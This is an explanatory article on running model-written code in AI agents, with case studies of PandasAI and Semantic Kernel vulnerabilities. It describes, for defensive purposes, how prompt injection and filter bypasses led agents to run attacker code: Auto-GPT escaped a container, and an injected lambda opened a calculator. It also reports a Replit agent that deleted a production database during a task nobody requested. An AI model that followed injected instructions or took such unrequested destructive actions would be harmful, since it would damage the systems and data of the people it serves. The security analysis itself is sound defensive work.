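# Untrusted code in AI agents and the isolation of its execution

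## Why an agent's code is settled only when it runs

An AI agent is a program that connects a language model to tools, so that the model's text can trigger actions such as reading a file, calling a web service or running a command. Running code is one of the most useful of these tools. A short program can add up a spreadsheet or rename a thousand files far more reliably than a model can by writing out the answer. But the computer then runs instructions that did not exist when its owner installed the agent. These instructions are untrusted code, meaning code whose author or final content the system running it cannot verify. The usual remedy is isolation, which means running the code in an environment that limits the damage it can do.

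Most of what untrusted code could damage is in the host process, the running program that operates the agent and holds its files, credentials and network access. Code that runs inside the host process can use all of these.

In December 2025, OWASP, a non-profit foundation known for its lists of common software weaknesses, gave the problem its own entry, "Unexpected Code Execution", in the *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. In that list, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) trace the problem to agents that turn natural language into running commands. Sotiropoulos (2026) adds in *Agentic Security*, a set of slides on the same list, that agents may produce scripts and execute them without strong validation.

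### From source text to a running program

In ordinary software development, a programmer writes the source code and a colleague reads it. An automated build then turns the code into a runnable program and tests it. The team deploys the program only after these steps, and the code that runs is the same code the colleague read.

Velida's *Preventing Unexpected Code Execution in AI Agents* describes an agent that follows this order. Biotrackr, a developer's side project, is a chatbot that answers questions about its owner's health data. Its twelve tools are ordinary functions compiled at build time. Adding another requires a change to the source, a review, tests that cover at least 70% of the code, and a scan of the finished package for known vulnerabilities. The model can choose among the tools and fill in their arguments, but it cannot create new ones.

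Having a model write the code does not by itself change this order. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes coding agents that open dozens of pull requests in an afternoon. A pull request is a proposed change that waits for approval before it joins the main code, so it still goes through review and build checks first, though the volume may tire the reviewers.

The usual order breaks down when an agent writes a program in answer to a request and runs it seconds later, because the code is now written after deployment. Usually no colleague reviews it, and no build tests or scans it. NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* describes a chain in which a user's input shapes the model's output, that output is code, and the application executes it without isolation. Any check has to fit into the seconds between writing the code and running it.

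The underlying mechanism is a built-in function, found in Python, JavaScript and many other languages, that runs a string of text as code. The interpreter first parses the string into a syntax tree, a structured form of the program in which an addition, for example, is a node with a branch for each of the two numbers. A checker can inspect this tree before the interpreter executes it. Once execution begins, the code can do anything the surrounding process can, unless something outside the code restricts it.

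### Where late code comes from

When a model writes a program, the user's request and all the other text in the model's input also shape the result. The program isn't settled until the model finishes writing it, and if it fails, the agent will often write another. Before deployment, a reviewer can read the agent's standing instructions, the libraries on the machine and some sample programs from test runs, but not the programs the agent will write later. Wang and Zheng (2026) observe in *Sandlock* that a single task may run package installers, tests and generated snippets dozens of times a minute. At that rate, a person couldn't read each one carefully before it runs.

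**External tool definitions.** A tool definition is the name, description and input schema that show a model what a tool does and how to call it, sometimes accompanied by the code that implements the tool. Third parties write these definitions, and many agents obtain them from separate servers over a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A reviewer can read the current definition, along with the implementing code if the author publishes it. But unless the agent pins that version, the server can later send a different one, so the content is final only when the agent loads it. Sotiropoulos lists tools that agents load dynamically and trust without strong verification as a supply-chain weakness.

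A tool's description matters even when no code comes with it, because the model reads it and acts on it. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a literature review, reports a study of 1,899 open-source MCP servers. In that study, 5.5% of the servers showed tool poisoning, in which a tool's definition contains instructions planted for the model, and 7.2% had traditional vulnerabilities.

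A user-entered expression is a short piece of code, such as a spreadsheet formula, that someone types into a field of an application and the application evaluates when it runs. Anyone who can edit the field can write one, and the text becomes final when they save it. A reviewer cannot see the expressions in advance but can see which language the evaluator accepts, which functions it offers, and what those functions can access. Of the kinds of code that become final only after review, expressions are the easiest to plan for because the vendor chooses how much the language can do.

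A fourth item, the tool argument, can be either data or code. It is the value a model fills in when it calls a tool, and it remains data unless the tool inserts it into a piece of code and evaluates the result.

### An agent totals a folder of invoices

Suppose an accounts clerk asks an agent to total a folder of forty invoices in pounds, leaving out any from before April. The agent can run Python, and it gets exchange rates from a tool on another company's server. The clerk types the date rule as a short expression in the application's filter field. This routine task already involves every kind of code that is settled only when it runs.

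The agent lists the folder, drafts a program and shows the clerk a summary of its steps: read forty files, convert the currencies and add up the amounts. The clerk approves it. The program fails because three of the invoices are scanned images with no text in them. The error message goes back to the model, which writes a second program that loads an extra library to recognise characters in images. If the clerk's approval covered the task and not the exact text of the program, the second program runs without further approval and produces the total.

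| | At deployment | At user approval | At execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's program | No text; only the fact that the agent may run Python, and with which libraries | A summary, perhaps the first draft | The second draft, which nobody has read |
| The exchange-rate tool | The server's address and the definition it sent that day | The tool's name and description, if the screen shows them | Whatever definition and code the server supplies now |
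| The clerk's date expression | The evaluator and its functions | The full text | The same text, applied to the dates in the files |
| The invoices | Nothing | Forty file names | The full contents, including any file that someone has since replaced |
| The powers of the host process | Folders, credentials and network access, all on record | The same, though the clerk may never see a list | The same |

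Only the bottom row is complete from the start. The developers can know what the program will be able to access, even though they cannot know what code it will contain.

The invoices come from outside the company, so one of them could contain a line addressed to the model instead of the clerk. This is prompt injection, text placed in a model's input that makes it follow someone else's instructions. If it works, the second draft does what the supplier's line asked for, under the clerk's approval. Sotiropoulos describes how Auto-GPT, an early open-source agent, visited a web page controlled by an attacker during a routine task. The page contained instructions to download and run a script, and Auto-GPT followed them. The script started inside a container, a group of processes with a restricted view of the system, but escaped to the host machine because the container was misconfigured.

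The example also shows a check-to-use gap, an interval in which something can change after it is checked but before it is used. The computer runs a different draft from the one the clerk checked. Security texts call this problem time-of-check to time-of-use. Even if the program stays the same, its files can change, for example if somebody swaps an invoice after the agent has listed the folder. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 66 user tasks to measure the problem in agents and tests three countermeasures: rewriting prompts, monitoring whether the checked state has changed, and fusing tools so that check and use happen together. Combined, the three reduced the share of executed runs with such a vulnerability from 12% to 8%.

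### What a check in advance can settle

As the table shows, the simpler reason checking in advance falls short is that most of the code does not exist yet. One could inspect the second draft after the model finishes writing it and before the computer runs it. This is worth doing, but an old result in the theory of computation limits what such an inspection can establish.

Rice's theorem, published in 1953, applies to any question about what programs do when they run, provided the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. No procedure can answer such a question correctly for every program in a general-purpose language. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) gives two examples for agents: whether a program calls only approved services, and whether it stays within its refund limit.

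Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever delete the folder of invoices. For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P, sealed off from the files, and then deletes the folder. The new program deletes the folder if and only if P ends, so the checker could also be used to find out whether P ends. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that for every program, so no such checker can exist.

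*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes and performs a forbidden operation if it finds one. The program is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, a question mathematicians have not settled since the eighteenth century. According to the paper, watching a program for long enough will confirm any violation of a "never do this" rule, but no general method confirms every safe program as safe.

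Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, extend the argument from single programs to whole agents. They describe an agent as a loop in which the model requests a program, a computing device runs it, and the output is added to the model's input for the next round. They construct an agent that runs a harmless program first and a dangerous one only if the first finishes, so predicting what the agent will do again requires predicting whether a program finishes. Limiting memory and running time makes the question answerable in principle, but it is then PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows an efficient general method for solving problems of that kind.

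Both papers are preprints. Their foundations are standard, but how much they bear on practice is harder to judge, because the theorems are about the worst case. When Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, about 1.6% broke the safety rule. Among the programs whose true status he could establish, a test that watched for 128 steps caught every one that broke it. He then tested eight checkers against programs built to defeat them, each of which runs the checker on itself and does the opposite of what it predicts. Seven of the checkers failed every time, and only the one that simulated the program for its full time limit withstood them.

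The paper acknowledges that random programs poorly represent what a model writes, but the contrast is still useful. A benign invoice program is probably easy to judge, while a program produced by a successful prompt injection is the most likely to have a determined author. Real filters also tend to fail for simpler reasons than Rice's theorem. NVIDIA reports that attackers have bypassed them through functions in libraries that the filters' designers trusted.

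The theorem applies only to behaviour, and only in languages that can express any computation. A checker can always decide from the syntax tree whether a program contains a loop or names a function outside a permitted list. In a small enough language, checking the text is also enough to establish what a program can do. If the clerk's date field accepts only comparisons between dates, and the evaluator runs nothing else, no expression in that field can delete a file.

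Linux uses a verifier for eBPF, a facility for loading small extension programs into the kernel. As Pérez-Acle describes it, the verifier admits only programs it can prove safe, so it also rejects some safe ones. In his tests on toy machines, a rule that admits only machines containing no forbidden operation accepted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states and 47.3% of those with five. Nobody would notice such a strict rule when the agent's task is a date filter, but reading scanned invoices requires a full programming language and third-party libraries, and there the rule would reject a lot of harmless code.

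When an agent needs a general-purpose programming language, a sandbox removes the need to predict what its code will do. A sandbox is an environment that limits what the code running in it can read, change or contact. The kernel, the core of the operating system, often enforces these limits. Programs must go through it to open a file or a network connection, so the limits still apply if the agent rewrites its code. Containers share the host's kernel, while a microVM, a small virtual machine that starts quickly, has its own.

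Sandbox limits are also hard to write in advance, because the agent has not yet chosen its steps. Wang and Zheng point out that installing a package needs network access that the tests that follow should not keep. A single set of rules written that early will be too strict for the installation or too loose for the tests.

### Browsers, plugins and database queries

These problems are largely old. Web browsers have run programs from strangers since the 1990s, and applications have long loaded plugins from other companies. Databases had a similar problem when websites pasted visitors' input directly into queries, which let a visitor type part of a query where the site expected a name. In penetration tests of two agent products, IBM also found old classes of weakness.

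The old remedies also apply to agents. Browser makers gave up on checking every script in advance and confined scripts instead. Plugin systems came to rely on signatures, version numbers and permission requests. Databases adopted parameterised queries, in which the application sends the query and the visitor's input separately, so the database never parses the input as code. Velida uses parameterised queries in Biotrackr and has each tool reject any date argument that does not parse as a date.

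Each of these remedies works less well for an agent. A prompt has no equivalent of the parameter slot. The model receives the clerk's request and the supplier's invoice as one stream of text, and nothing in the format stops a sentence in the invoice from working as an instruction. The database remedy therefore protects the tool's argument, but the invoice can still influence which argument the model chooses. Signatures and version numbers depend on code staying the same from one day to the next, and the model's second draft may run once and never again. Even if that draft were signed, the signature would show only where it came from, not whether it is any good.

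Confinement carries over to agents better than the other defences, but it interferes more with the code's work. A web page can do its job without access to the visitor's files, whereas the invoice program needs the invoices. Wang and Zheng note that one legitimate step often needs private data, contact with the outside world and exposure to untrusted content, a combination that lets an injected instruction send data away. A sandbox around the whole step cannot separate the three. They propose dividing the task into stages, so that the stage that reads untrusted content has no network access and the stage with network access never receives that content.

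### Mistakes as well as attacks

Calling code "untrusted" means that there is a lack of assurance about the code, whatever its author's motives. The second draft in the invoice story might delete the folder by accident, because of one wrong path in the step that cleans up its temporary files. Sotiropoulos cites an agent on Replit, a platform for building software, that generated a maintenance task nobody had requested and ran a command that deleted a production database, with no attacker involved. A filter that looks for signs of malice would have found little to flag, since deleting data is normal for a maintenance command.

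Smaller errors are more common. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* warns developers not to assume that a software package exists, or is safe, because a model suggested it, and notes that models often suggest names slightly different from real ones. Models also recommend versions that were current in their training data but now have known vulnerabilities. If an attacker has registered a package under the nearly right name, the invoice program will install the attacker's code while trying to read a scan, even though no one has tampered with the agent.

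## A data-analysis library that ran model-written Python in the host process

PandasAI is an open-source Python library that lets people ask questions about a table of data in ordinary English. A language model turns each question into a short program, and the library runs the program and returns the answer. In June 2024, NVIDIA's AI red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, reported to PandasAI's maintainers that a crafted question could make the library run harmful code on its host machine.

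NVIDIA found the flaw while reviewing an internal analytics tool. Its account of the discovery doesn't name the library, but the post gives the flaw's number in the public CVE catalogue, CVE-2024-12366, and thanks the PandasAI maintainers. *CVE-2024-12366 Detail* (2025), from the US government's NVD, confirms that the product is PandasAI. *CVE-2024-12366* (2025), from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists the severity as 9.8 out of 10.

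### From a question to a running program

The PandasAI project page gives an example with a table of ten countries and their revenues, and the question of which five have the highest sales. PandasAI handles a question like this in five steps.

1. The application, which might be a notebook on an analyst's laptop or a public website, passes the question and the table to the library.
2. The library builds a prompt from the question and a few sample rows. It replaces sensitive values with random ones and shuffles the rest. In a stricter privacy mode it sends only the column names.
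3. The model writes a Python program, in this case one that sorts the table by revenue and keeps the top five rows.
4. The library checks the program's text and hands it to Python's built-in function for running a string as code. The program now runs inside the application's own process.
5. The program stores its answer in a variable, and the library returns that value to the user.

The user normally sees only the answer. The answer printed on the project page is China, the United States, Japan, Germany and Australia, although the United Kingdom (3,200) is ahead of Australia (2,600) in the page's table. A reader can catch that error by checking the table, but couldn't tell from the answer if the program had also copied a file.

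Outside text can shape the program through the question or through the table. OSV's *Code execution in pandasai* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes an earlier flaw that involved the table. In versions up to 1.5.17, a feature for generating synthetic data would turn an English description hidden in a table into a program and run it. This matters because the person asking the question often got the table from someone else. Shuffling the values protects privacy but leaves the wording inside each cell intact, and even the stricter mode sends the column names to the model.

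NVIDIA's tool had two more stages before code generation. A guardrail prompt told a model which topics to accept, and another step extracted two values from the request, the data wanted and the chart type. Both stages passed text along, so the red team could write a request that got through them and still determined what code the model wrote.

CERT/CC's *PandasAI interactive prompt function can be exploited to run arbitrary Python code* (2025), a note from the vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, explains that injected code runs "within the context of the process running PandasAI". It therefore has the application's files, database password and network access, none of which a program needs to sort ten countries.

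The severity of the flaw depends on who can type the question. An analyst working alone on a laptop can already do everything the flaw allows, so the risk comes mainly from tables that other people supply. On a public website, the flaw lets every visitor do these things.

### Filters on the question and the code

According to CERT/CC, the library had protections against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules), a ban on importing certain modules, and lists of what the code may use. NVIDIA calls this kind of filtering sanitisation, and its red team bypassed all of these defences.

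The simplest filter looks for suspicious words in the question. According to the change log reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of pandas-ai*, version 2.2.15 stops the filter from flagging harmless phrases such as "through osmosis". The filter probably flagged that phrase because "osmosis" begins with "os", the name of the Python module that gives access to the operating system. It would also miss a request that described a harmful action without using any listed word. GitLab's *CVE-2023-39661* (2023) records a flaw that let remote attackers run code through one of these checks, the library's jailbreak-detection function.

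Filtering the generated program is more promising, because the program is what will run. PandasAI used a blocklist, which forbids the names on it and permits everything else. Version 2.2.10 added `os`, `io`, `chr` and `.b64decode` to the list. `os` and `io` are modules for working with the operating system and with files. `chr` converts numbers into characters and `.b64decode` decodes encoded text, so a program could use either to produce a forbidden name without writing it out. Blocking them prevents those two methods, but Python has many other ways to build a string, and the filter can't match a name that the program puts together only as it runs.

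The restriction on imports was an allowlist. PandasAI's *Custom whitelisted dependencies* explains that generated code could use only approved modules unless the developer added others. This is stronger than a blocklist because anything the author forgot to list is forbidden. However, the allowlist only restricted what the program itself imported. Python libraries import other libraries for their own use, and code can often reach those through the approved library. NVIDIA's red team used this route to call dangerous functions that the program had never imported itself.

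Version 2.4.0 narrowed the allowlist to particular functions within each library. This addressed the right weakness, but the list was an ordinary object in the same process as the program it was meant to restrict. In NVIDIA's published demonstration, the generated program adds a name to the allowlist and then uses it. NVIDIA replaced the language model with a stub that always returned the same program, so the demonstration tests the library's controls separately from how easily a model can be persuaded, and a more cautious model would not have fixed those controls.

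LlamaIndex, a framework for connecting language models to data, had a similar weakness. HiddenLayer's *SAI Security Advisory* (2024) reports that the framework's checker permitted a function from the pandas data library that loads Python's "pickle" files. These files store Python objects, and loading one can run code contained in it, so the permitted function was dangerous on its own. The vendor replied that the package was experimental and that its documentation warned users to take precautions.

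Each of these filters covers the forms of attack its author thought of, and a stricter filter also rejects more legitimate code. One developer reported on GitHub that PandasAI refused a program as malicious even though the developer had expressly allowed the `io` module. Version 2.4.2 added a setting that turns off the security checks, which a developer with a stalled report has an obvious reason to use. The maintainers of Vizro, another library that generates code for working with data, warn that such safeguards "can never be 100% effective" and recommend an isolated environment.

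### A model that checks for malicious code

PandasAI's maintainers then added a check that doesn't depend on a fixed list, a security agent introduced in version 2.2.9. NVIDIA describes it as using a language model to verify that code is safe, while PandasAI's *Introduction to the Advanced Security Agent* describes it as identifying whether a query can generate malicious code. The feature is in beta and may require a licence. It only works if developers create it separately and attach it to the main agent.

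There is a good case for a check like this, which adds roughly one model call and needs no new servers. A model can also compare a program with its purpose, which a word list can't do. If a program meant to rank countries by sales also deletes a folder, a second model has a decent chance of catching the deletion, whatever names the program uses. The check is probably most useful for ordinary mistakes, because they aren't designed to evade it.

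An attacker, though, can adapt to the check. NVIDIA objects that model-based checks can still be bypassed because generated code is so hard to constrain. The checking model reads text that the attacker has influenced, so the attacker can try to mislead it too. A check that catches 99 out of 100 harmful programs would protect very well against accidents, but an attacker can keep trying. If an attacker sends 100 different programs, each with an independent 1% chance of passing, the probability that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. An attacker who learns from each refusal should do better.

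The disclosure history only partly supports NVIDIA's objection. On 20 November 2024 PandasAI confirmed that its changes stopped NVIDIA's first demonstration, and five days later NVIDIA sent a new one that bypassed them. NVIDIA does not report whether the security agent was on during that test or how often the agent fails. The exchange is therefore better evidence against patching individual bypasses than against the model-based check.

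A model's review of code is best used as one layer of protection among several. KodeAgent, a small agent framework, makes it the fourth of five steps, after a syntax check, an import allowlist and a search for disguised code. The last step runs the program, either on the host machine or in a sandbox. If the developer chooses the host, a program that passes the review runs without further safeguards.

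### Moving the program into a container

The maintainers' other addition, *feat(sandbox): adding docker sandbox* (ArslanSaleem, 2025), is an extension that runs generated code in a Docker container instead of the host process. The project merged it on 28 January 2025, two weeks before CERT/CC published its note. PandasAI's *Code Execution and Sandbox Environment* describes a container with no network connection, a protected file system and limits on computing resources.

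Even if a program gets past every filter, it can't use the application's network access or read secrets in the application's process unless it escapes the container.

The container cannot protect the data that the program needs. ChatGPT's data-analysis feature also runs Python in Docker containers. In *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part II*, a study for the security company Trend Micro, Park showed that code injected there could leave a program running in the background that altered links in documents the user uploaded later. The container reset when the session ended, but a session could last several hours. NVIDIA therefore recommends isolating each execution, so that any damage stays within one session or one user's data.

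The isolation is also incomplete if the host still runs part of what the model wrote. Ka7arotto reports in *Arbitrary File Read in latest pandas-ai* that PandasAI's sandbox extracts the database queries from a generated program and runs them outside the container. It may do this because the container is offline, so the program can't fetch data from a database itself. But DuckDB, the database engine that PandasAI uses for local data, can read other files on the machine by default. A model-written query could therefore read the server's files even though the Python code stays in the container. Ka7arotto proposes turning off DuckDB's access to local files or restricting it to named folders.

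PandasAI filters these queries for safety, but NVD's *CVE-2026-4997 Detail* records a flaw in that filter too. In versions up to 3.0.0, the flaw lets an attacker reach files outside the intended folders.

NVIDIA rates running the code with no sandbox as high risk, a Docker container on the application's machine as medium, and a separate machine as low. More separation takes more engineering. Pigment (2026), a company that built its own sandbox for model-written Python, needed it to work both on developers' machines and in production with little effect on speed. The company also wanted to avoid a new supplier, because it would first have to check the supplier's price, security and compliance.

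In its post, NVIDIA calls isolation mandatory for any AI-driven code execution and treats filtering as a supplement. Taken alone, its summary, "Sanitize where possible, but sandbox where necessary," can sound as if sandboxing were optional in many cases. The PandasAI case supports the stricter position, at least where strangers can influence the question or the data.

### What the library does by default now

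The published remedies for the 2024 flaw left much of the protection to the developer. CERT/CC describes a new security setting with three levels (standard, advanced and none) and points to the sandbox. GitHub Advisory Database's *PandasAI interactive prompt function Remote Code Execution (RCE)* (2025) lists no patched version.

In *Remote Code Execution via Default Insecure exec() in CodeExecutor*, YLChen-007 writes that the developers removed the old syntax-tree checks in version 3 as they moved towards Docker, but never made the container the default. Unless a developer supplies a sandbox, the library runs the model's program in the host process with all of Python's built-in functions available. A default installation of version 3.0.0 therefore has fewer safeguards against harmful Python than the version NVIDIA criticised.

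YLChen-007 tested this on a stand-in server that reproduced the relevant code path. The test shows what happens when a harmful program reaches that code, but not how often a real model would write one. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-4998* (2026) rates the flaw medium (6.9), although the reporter called it critical. The record, published in March 2026, lists no fix and includes a note that the vendor did not respond.

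The maintainers' instructions are consistent with this account. A developer who wants the container has to install an extra package, have Docker running and enable the sandbox. The maintainers strongly recommend the sandbox for public-facing applications, untrusted input, production use, sensitive data and systems that several customers share, which covers nearly every use except an analyst experimenting alone with harmless data.

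## Semantic Kernel: a search argument that became Python code

Semantic Kernel is Microsoft's open-source framework for building AI agents. It shows a language model a set of tools and passes the model's arguments to ordinary code. In a security blog post on 7 May, Microsoft (2026) described two flaws in the framework, both already fixed, that let a prompt injection run code on the machine hosting the agent.

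PandasAI ran whole programs that a model had written. In CVE-2026-26030, one of the Semantic Kernel flaws, the model filled in only a single tool argument, the name of a city, and the framework turned it into Python.

### From a city name to a Python function

Microsoft's researchers demonstrated the flaw with a hotel finder. They put hotel records in the framework's In-Memory Vector Store, which keeps data in the agent's memory instead of an external database, and gave the model a search tool that takes a city as an argument. When a user asks for hotels in Paris, the search works like this.

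1. The model calls the search tool with "Paris" as the city.
2. The framework inserts the city into a line of text, `lambda x: x.city == 'Paris'`. In Python, a lambda is a short function without a name. This one takes a record, `x`, and returns true if the record's city is Paris.
3. The framework evaluates the text as code, which produces a working function.
4. The store applies the function to every record and keeps the hotels in Paris.
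5. The framework ranks those hotels by how closely their content matches the request.

The city is data when the model outputs it. In step 2 it becomes part of a program's source text, where Python treats it as data only because it is between two quotation marks. This works as long as the city's name contains no quotation mark.

L'Aquila, a city in central Italy, has one. (The example is the author's own, not Microsoft's.) The framework would produce this line:

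`lambda x: x.city == 'L'Aquila'`

Python reads the apostrophe in `L'Aquila` as the closing quotation mark. The string ends after `L`, Python treats `Aquila` as code, and the last quotation mark opens a string that never closes. Python reports a syntax error and the traveller gets no hotel results, even though nobody attempted an attack.

An attacker needs a value whose text after the apostrophe is valid Python. Microsoft's researchers wrote a prompt that told the model to call the search tool with such a value, and the agent's machine opened the Windows calculator. Opening the calculator is a common, harmless way to show that outside code has run. The code ran in the host process, so it could have used anything the agent could. Asking the user to approve each tool call might not have helped much, because the call was still to the hotel search tool.

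### Why the original check failed

The framework's developers had foreseen that someone might put code in a filter, so before evaluating the text, the framework parsed it into a syntax tree and applied a three-part check.

- The text had to be a single lambda expression. This ruled out larger pieces of code, such as import statements and class definitions.
- No name or attribute in the tree could appear on a blocklist of dangerous identifiers, such as the functions that open files or run text as code.
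- The evaluation took place with Python's built-in functions removed, so code that passed the first two parts still could not call them.

Microsoft considers this approach solid in theory, but the researchers' input got past all three parts.

The rule about lambdas restricts only the outer form of the text. A lambda can contain a long, complicated expression. The injected code sat inside the lambda that the framework had already started, so the whole text was still a single lambda.

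The blocklist lacked several names the researchers used. Such a list is hard to complete in Python because every value is linked to its type and types are linked to one another. Code can follow these links from an ordinary value to powerful parts of the running program, including those that load modules. The check also covered only plain names and attributes written with a dot, so it missed bracket notation, although the researchers did not need that gap.

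Removing the built-in functions takes away their names, but the objects those names referred to stay in memory. The researchers' code started from an ordinary value and followed the links between objects, so it never had to call a built-in function by name.

The three parts were less independent than they looked because they shared a weakness. The attack needed only the objects that the code already had, and none of the parts limited what the code could do with those objects.

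### A list of permitted syntax

The repaired check has four rules. An allowlist of syntax-tree node types permits only safe constructs, such as comparisons, boolean logic, arithmetic and literal values. A second allowlist names the functions that a filter may call. A blocklist forbids attributes that lead from a value to its class and from there to other objects. The only plain name a filter may use is the lambda's parameter, which is `x` in the hotel example.

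| What the filter contains | Original check | Repaired check |
|---|---|---|
| A comparison of the record's city with a fixed string | Permitted | Permitted |
| A plain name other than `x` | Permitted unless on the blocklist | Rejected |
| A call to a function | Permitted unless its name is on the blocklist | Rejected unless the function is on the allowlist |
| An attribute of an object | Permitted unless on the blocklist | Permitted unless on the blocklist |
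| A kind of syntax the designer never thought about | Permitted | Rejected |

The last row shows why the allowlist differs in kind from a longer blocklist. The designer of a complete blocklist has to know every dangerous feature of Python and of every library in the process, and a new release of any of them can make the list incomplete again. An allowlist only requires knowing what a search filter needs. Both designers will forget something, but an omission from the blocklist lets an attack through and may go unnoticed for years, whereas an omission from the allowlist breaks a legitimate filter, and the developer who wrote that filter will report the problem.

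The allowlist also restricts the language to something close to the clerk's date field in the invoice example. Filtering a full language instead is hard. For example, users of the workflow tool n8n type JavaScript expressions, and its developers had to repair their expression filter repeatedly.

The repair still contains a blocklist. A hotel filter has to read the attribute `x.city`, so the allowlist permits attributes in general, and the blocklist has to exclude the dangerous ones. A stricter design would permit only the fields that the developer defined for the record, such as a hotel's city, name and price.

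The release history suggests that this remaining blocklist was necessary. According to the notes for version 1.39.2, reproduced on the release-tracking site NewReleases, a developer "inversed the filter logic" of the in-memory store. This may well refer to the switch from a blocklist to an allowlist. Version 1.39.2 was still vulnerable, and the fix came in 1.39.4. GitLab's *CVE-2026-26030* (2026) says that the fix blocks dangerous attribute names, and the security company Miggo interprets the code the same way. If the 1.39.2 note does refer to the allowlist, then an allowlist of node types was not enough while any attribute could pass. Morph (2026) lists a further "refinement" of the filter on 12 March, after the fix.

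### Comparing the city directly

The default hotel search only tests whether two strings are equal, so it doesn't need to evaluate any text as code. The framework could keep the supplied city in a variable and compare it with the city field of each record. The apostrophe in L'Aquila would then be an ordinary character, and the framework wouldn't need a code check that an attacker could bypass. Parameterised database queries use the same idea.

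Semantic Kernel used to have an interface closer to this. In a post on its redesigned Python stores, Microsoft (2025) describes replacing calls such as `equal_to("category", "AI")`, which pass the field and the value separately, with lambda expressions. Developers could then combine several conditions in one filter and get suggestions and error messages from their editors as they typed. A filter written in the source code is also safe, because it goes through review with the rest of the code. The danger came from the default search tool, which built the same kind of expression at run time from an argument supplied by the model.

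Semantic Kernel used lambdas for both so that a developer could write one filter and use it with several databases. A copy of the source code on Morph shows that the framework's shared code parses each lambda and translates it into a form that suits the particular store. Python never runs the lambda during this translation. The in-memory store probably ran the lambda itself because it has no external database to query.

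Direct comparison would lose some of this flexibility. A filter for hotels under £100 with a pool needs more than equality, so the framework would have to offer operations such as "less than" and "contains", each taking its value separately. That is more work to build and less pleasant to write than a lambda. The default search tool, though, only had to support equality.

The developers seem to have settled on something in between. In the copy on Morph, the framework still assembles a lambda as text, but first uses a function to format the value as a literal. If this is done correctly, all of L'Aquila stays inside the quotation marks and the search works, whereas the allowlist can only reject the broken expression. Without proper formatting, a value could also get past the allowlist by using permitted comparisons and boolean logic to change the filter's meaning, for example to return hotels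 in every city. That is harmless for hotels, but it would leak data in an application where the same condition decides whose records a user may see.

According to Microsoft's documentation, developers using the framework's .NET version write filters as typed expressions in their own code. This avoids the problem because the framework does not assemble filters from text at run time. The records for CVE-2026-26030 accordingly list only the Python package.

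### A file-transfer helper that the model could call

The other flaw, CVE-2026-25592, involved an agent that already ran its code in a sandbox. Semantic Kernel includes a plugin, SessionsPythonPlugin, that sends model-written Python to an isolated session in Microsoft's cloud. The session has its own file system and can't access the machine where the agent runs.

People usually want a result from such a session, like a chart or a cleaned-up spreadsheet, so the plugin has helper functions that upload files to the session and download files from it. These helpers run on the host because every transfer starts or ends there.

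In the .NET version, developers annotate a function to have the framework offer it to the model as a tool. The framework then sends the model the function's name and parameters. Someone had put this annotation on the download helper by mistake. One of the helper's parameters was a file path on the host, and the helper saved the downloaded file to whatever path it was given.

A prompt injection could now make the model combine two legitimate tools. The model would use the first to create a script inside the session, where it could not harm the host. It would then use the second to save the script in a folder whose contents Windows runs when a user signs in. At the next sign-in, the script would run on the host, outside the sandbox.

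The sandbox correctly isolated the session's code, but the download helper ran outside the sandbox and took its instructions from the model. PandasAI's container had a similar gap, because database queries ran outside it. Two tools for confining JavaScript inside one process, vm2 and isolated-vm, have also had flaws in the code that carries data across the boundary.

The upload helper had the reverse problem in both the Python and .NET versions. It accepted any path on the host, so an injected instruction could copy a password file or login key into the session, where model-written code could read it.

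Microsoft's main fix was to remove the annotation that exposed the download helper to the model. Now only the developer's own code can call the helper. This breaks the chain, but an agent can no longer fetch a finished chart on its own unless the developer writes a tool for it. Such a tool could let the model name the file while the host always sets the folder.

The repair also checks the path when a developer's code calls the helper. It resolves the path to its full form before testing whether it lies in a permitted folder, because a path can begin with the name of a permitted folder and then lead outside it. Microsoft added similar protections to uploads, but says developers have to turn them on.

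The framework's maintainers have since hardened the default settings of another tool that moves files, a plugin for downloading them from the web. The change, dated 18 March 2026 in the commit list on Morph, is marked as one that could break existing applications.

### Which installations were vulnerable

| | Search flaw (CVE-2026-26030) | File-transfer flaw (CVE-2026-25592) |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | Python package; search tool backed by the in-memory store, with the default filter | SessionsPythonPlugin |
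| First fixed version | Python 1.39.4 | .NET 1.71.0; Python 1.39.3 |
| Workaround | Avoid the in-memory store in production | Check the local path before every transfer |

The attacker also had to influence the agent's input, either by typing a question or by planting text in something the agent would read.

MITRE's catalogue entry *Microsoft Semantic Kernel InMemoryVectorStore filter functionality vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026) gives the search flaw the maximum severity score of 10. Its entry *Semantic Kernel has an Arbitrary File Write via AI Agent Function Calling* (2026) gives the file-transfer flaw the same score. These scores measure how bad a successful attack would be and give little indication of how many agents were at risk. Semantic Kernel has more than 27,000 stars on GitHub, but Microsoft's documentation describes the in-memory store as useful mainly for prototypes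 and fast work in memory, so probably only a small share of production agents relied on it. In February 2026, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, recorded no known exploitation of either flaw.

Teams that upgraded promptly may still have missed the fix for the file-transfer flaw. Its record first listed 1.70.0 as the fixed .NET version, as Lutra Security's *Semantic Kernel has an Arbitrary File Write via AI Agent Function Calling* (2026) still shows, and a later revision changed this to 1.71.0. The advisory's title and description mention only .NET, but the package data in GCVE's *GHSA-2WW3-72RP-WPP4* (2026) also lists Python versions before 1.39.3 as affected. A separate entry for the Python package, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-531* (2026), appeared on 29 June, almost five months after the original advisory. Python users who upgraded to 1.39.4 for the search flaw have both fixes. Wiz's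 *CVE-2026-26030* dates that release to 10 February.

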